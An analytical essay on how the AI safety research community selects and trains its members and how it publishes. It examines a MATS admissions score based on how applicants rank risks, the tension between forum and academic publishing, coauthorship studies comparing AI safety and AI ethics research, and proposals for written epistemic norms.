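Streams were about four times as likely to rank someone with a score in the highest fifth as someone with a score in the lowest. The score had an AUC of 0.65 among all applicants and 0.61 among finalists on the empirical track. It therefore kept about three-quarters of its advantage over chance among those finalists, and the intervals around the two figures overlap. MATS nonetheless takes the difference to mean that the score had little further predictive value by the final stage.

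The score may partly repeat what MATS's other measures capture. Adding it to the composite raised the AUC among finalists by only 0.028 (interval −0.006 to 0.062). MATS doesn't say whether it used the score in the first screen or showed it to mentors.

A charity that wants to reduce catastrophic risks has good reason to ask applicants which risks they take seriously. MATS says it wants people who are "genuinely committed" to alignment and security. A fellow who has thought about these risks will probably choose a more useful project and spend less of a ten-week programme catching up. The score also predicted selection better than a count of the ways applicants had engaged with AI safety, which had an AUC of 0.53. That count is a crude measure, but it should have done better if mentors had simply favoured people with many programmes on their CVs.

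The same result also fits a preference for agreement, since it suggests that applicants' opinions mattered more than the number of courses and groups they had joined. Applicants can also learn the expected order by reading the forums, so selecting for that order would reward familiarity with the community as much as independent thought.

Scoring everyone against a single ranking of risks makes it hard to tell disagreement from ignorance. Suppose applicants rank five risks and get a point for each of the ten pairs they put in the same order as the reference ranking. A specialist in discrimination by AI systems might move that risk from last place to first and agree with the rest of the ranking. That reverses four pairs, so the specialist scores 6 out of 10, while random guessing would average 5.

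The score therefore measures agreement directly, and measures understanding only to the extent that well-informed people agree. In Anthropic's TASTE study, safety researchers agreed barely more often than chance about which of two research proposals was better. They may agree more about broad categories of risk, and MATS could check by giving the same question to experts with different views.

The analysis recommends keeping the score but not trusting it blindly. It also mentions a memo by Chris Ackerman, who wants MATS to filter more aggressively for commitment to AI safety. Before doing so, MATS could test whether the score predicts mentors' ratings of research as well as their ratings of mission alignment. It could also ask for a short written explanation and have people who disagree about the risks grade it. Knowledgeable dissenters should do well on that test, unlike people who have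 memorised the expected order.

If the score mostly measures agreement, its effect could grow with each round of selection. If equal numbers of people from the highest and lowest fifths applied, about 80% of those ranked would come from the highest fifth, at the rates in the table. If a later employer chose among them with the same preference, that share would rise to about 94%. The people hired would then agree about the risks far more than the original applicants did, even if nobody had changed their mind.

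### Standing among academics

Reviewers at machine learning conferences have to read the papers assigned to them, while nobody on LessWrong has to read a stranger's post. But a forum reader can point out a mistake within an hour, and the author can reply, whereas a conference author may wait months for a few paragraphs of criticism.

Some academics think forum users have cut themselves off from relevant work. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability. They say these newcomers pay little attention to the main academic conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. David Krueger has warned on LessWrong that unsupported claims on the site, such as the claim that AIs will be "rational agents", lead some established researchers to dismiss its users as overconfident beginners.

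A good reputation on the forums could be a disadvantage at a university. The applicant to the Alignment Forum wrote in 2021 that candidates for professorships avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks because they wouldn't get an offer if they did. That has probably changed. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academics have no trouble finding students. She compares the earlier suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion.

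Researchers who prefer the forums usually defend them for their speed. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. The Alignment Forum's FAQ similarly lists immediate publication, public rating of quality and easy linking between posts as advantages. Transformer says that both forums host detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues. Peer review also has serious faults. So many overworked reviewers now delegate reviews to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice.

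Researchers can reasonably post results before a conference accepts them to save time, but speed is a poor excuse for missing earlier work. A literature search might take an afternoon, while repeating a known method can waste months. LessWrong's moderators already object when newcomers go over old topics, and some academics make much the same complaint about forum research that repeats work in the academic literature.

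Nobody seems to have measured how often rediscovery happens. Someone could sample forum posts and conference papers that claim a new interpretability method, then ask specialists to look for earlier versions of each method. The study would need the conference papers for comparison because academics also miss one another's work.

### Whether the community narrows its research

Transformer argues that a small, homogeneous community has concentrated its research in a few clusters when it should have pursued a wider range of approaches. The claim is plausible in such a close-knit field, but the article rests mainly on interviews. A reader replies in a comment, also without giving figures, that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference and that the criticism applies much less to governance research.

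The forums provide a few examples of narrowing. One user, who became interested in alignment in late 2021, followed the Alignment Forum's list of four introductory series and didn't realise that anything important lay outside it. He started with the first series, on theoretical problems with AI agents, and found it confusing. He called his experience "just one data point". Another user later complained that the list had nothing on interpretability.

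That complaint also shows how much the field had changed. By the time Transformer's article appeared, interpretability had become very popular, and Google DeepMind had just pulled back from part of its own interpretability research. Researchers are evidently willing to change direction, though they may all be following a few influential groups.

Roytburg and Miller collected the largest relevant dataset for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, with 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics research mostly concerns present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems. Roytburg and Miller classified papers by counting keywords from each field, then examined coauthorship among authors with at least two papers.

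They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Those two percentages imply about 2.77 collaborations within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every one between the fields, so 4.91 of every 5.91 collaborations, or 83.1%, stayed within one field. If the same people had chosen partners at random, about 51% would still have done so. The fields are therefore separated, but "over 80%" makes the separation sound greater than it is.

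The calculation also has no category for people who work in both fields, though Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of their repeat authors as mixed. They must have either left these authors out or assigned each to one side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the fields. However, they define "mixed" broadly, since one ethics keyword in a career of safety papers seems to be enough.

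They also describe the links between the fields as dependent on a small elite. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the field labels at random. Most of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which is common in science. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is a clearer sign of separation.

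None of this tests whether AI safety research itself has become narrower, since two fields can remain separate while each covers a wide range of ideas. The study also excludes preprints and forum posts, and so leaves out much of the work that critics call insular. A better test would track the variety of topics within safety over several years, including on the forums, and compare it with that of another field that grew as fast.

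Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human participants less than others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. That could lead the field to neglect harms that appear only when people use AI systems. But 71% of the sample worked in academia, and most were recruited through a single conference on safe and ethical AI. A preference for technical methods in this sample could easily come from computer science training, without any influence from LessWrong.

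### Proposals for written norms

Some researchers want to make the field's standards explicit, so that readers depend less on knowing and trusting an author. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that measure safety and fairness together, and joint conference tracks with reviewers from both fields. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a code of eight principles, with a scoring scheme for conferences, funders and laboratories. One principle calls for independent verification, and another for a structured account of what remains uncertain. The code is meant to make claims about safety easier to check, but it doesn't certify that an AI system is safe.

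Navaie tried out part of the argument on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0 to 28%, and Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field.

The evidence for this is weak. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, though a larger study with two coders is under way. Replications also usually appear after the original paper, so it can't cite them. Looking for later papers that repeated each experiment would be a fairer test. Doing the same for ordinary machine learning papers would show whether safety research is any worse.

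A written code could still help newcomers by telling them in advance what evidence established researchers expect. They now have to work out the forums' standards partly from the votes they receive. Independent verification could be harder for them, because they would have to persuade another team to check their work, which a well-known researcher can do with an email. A conference or funder that required verification would need to find the checkers itself to avoid giving people with contacts another advantage.
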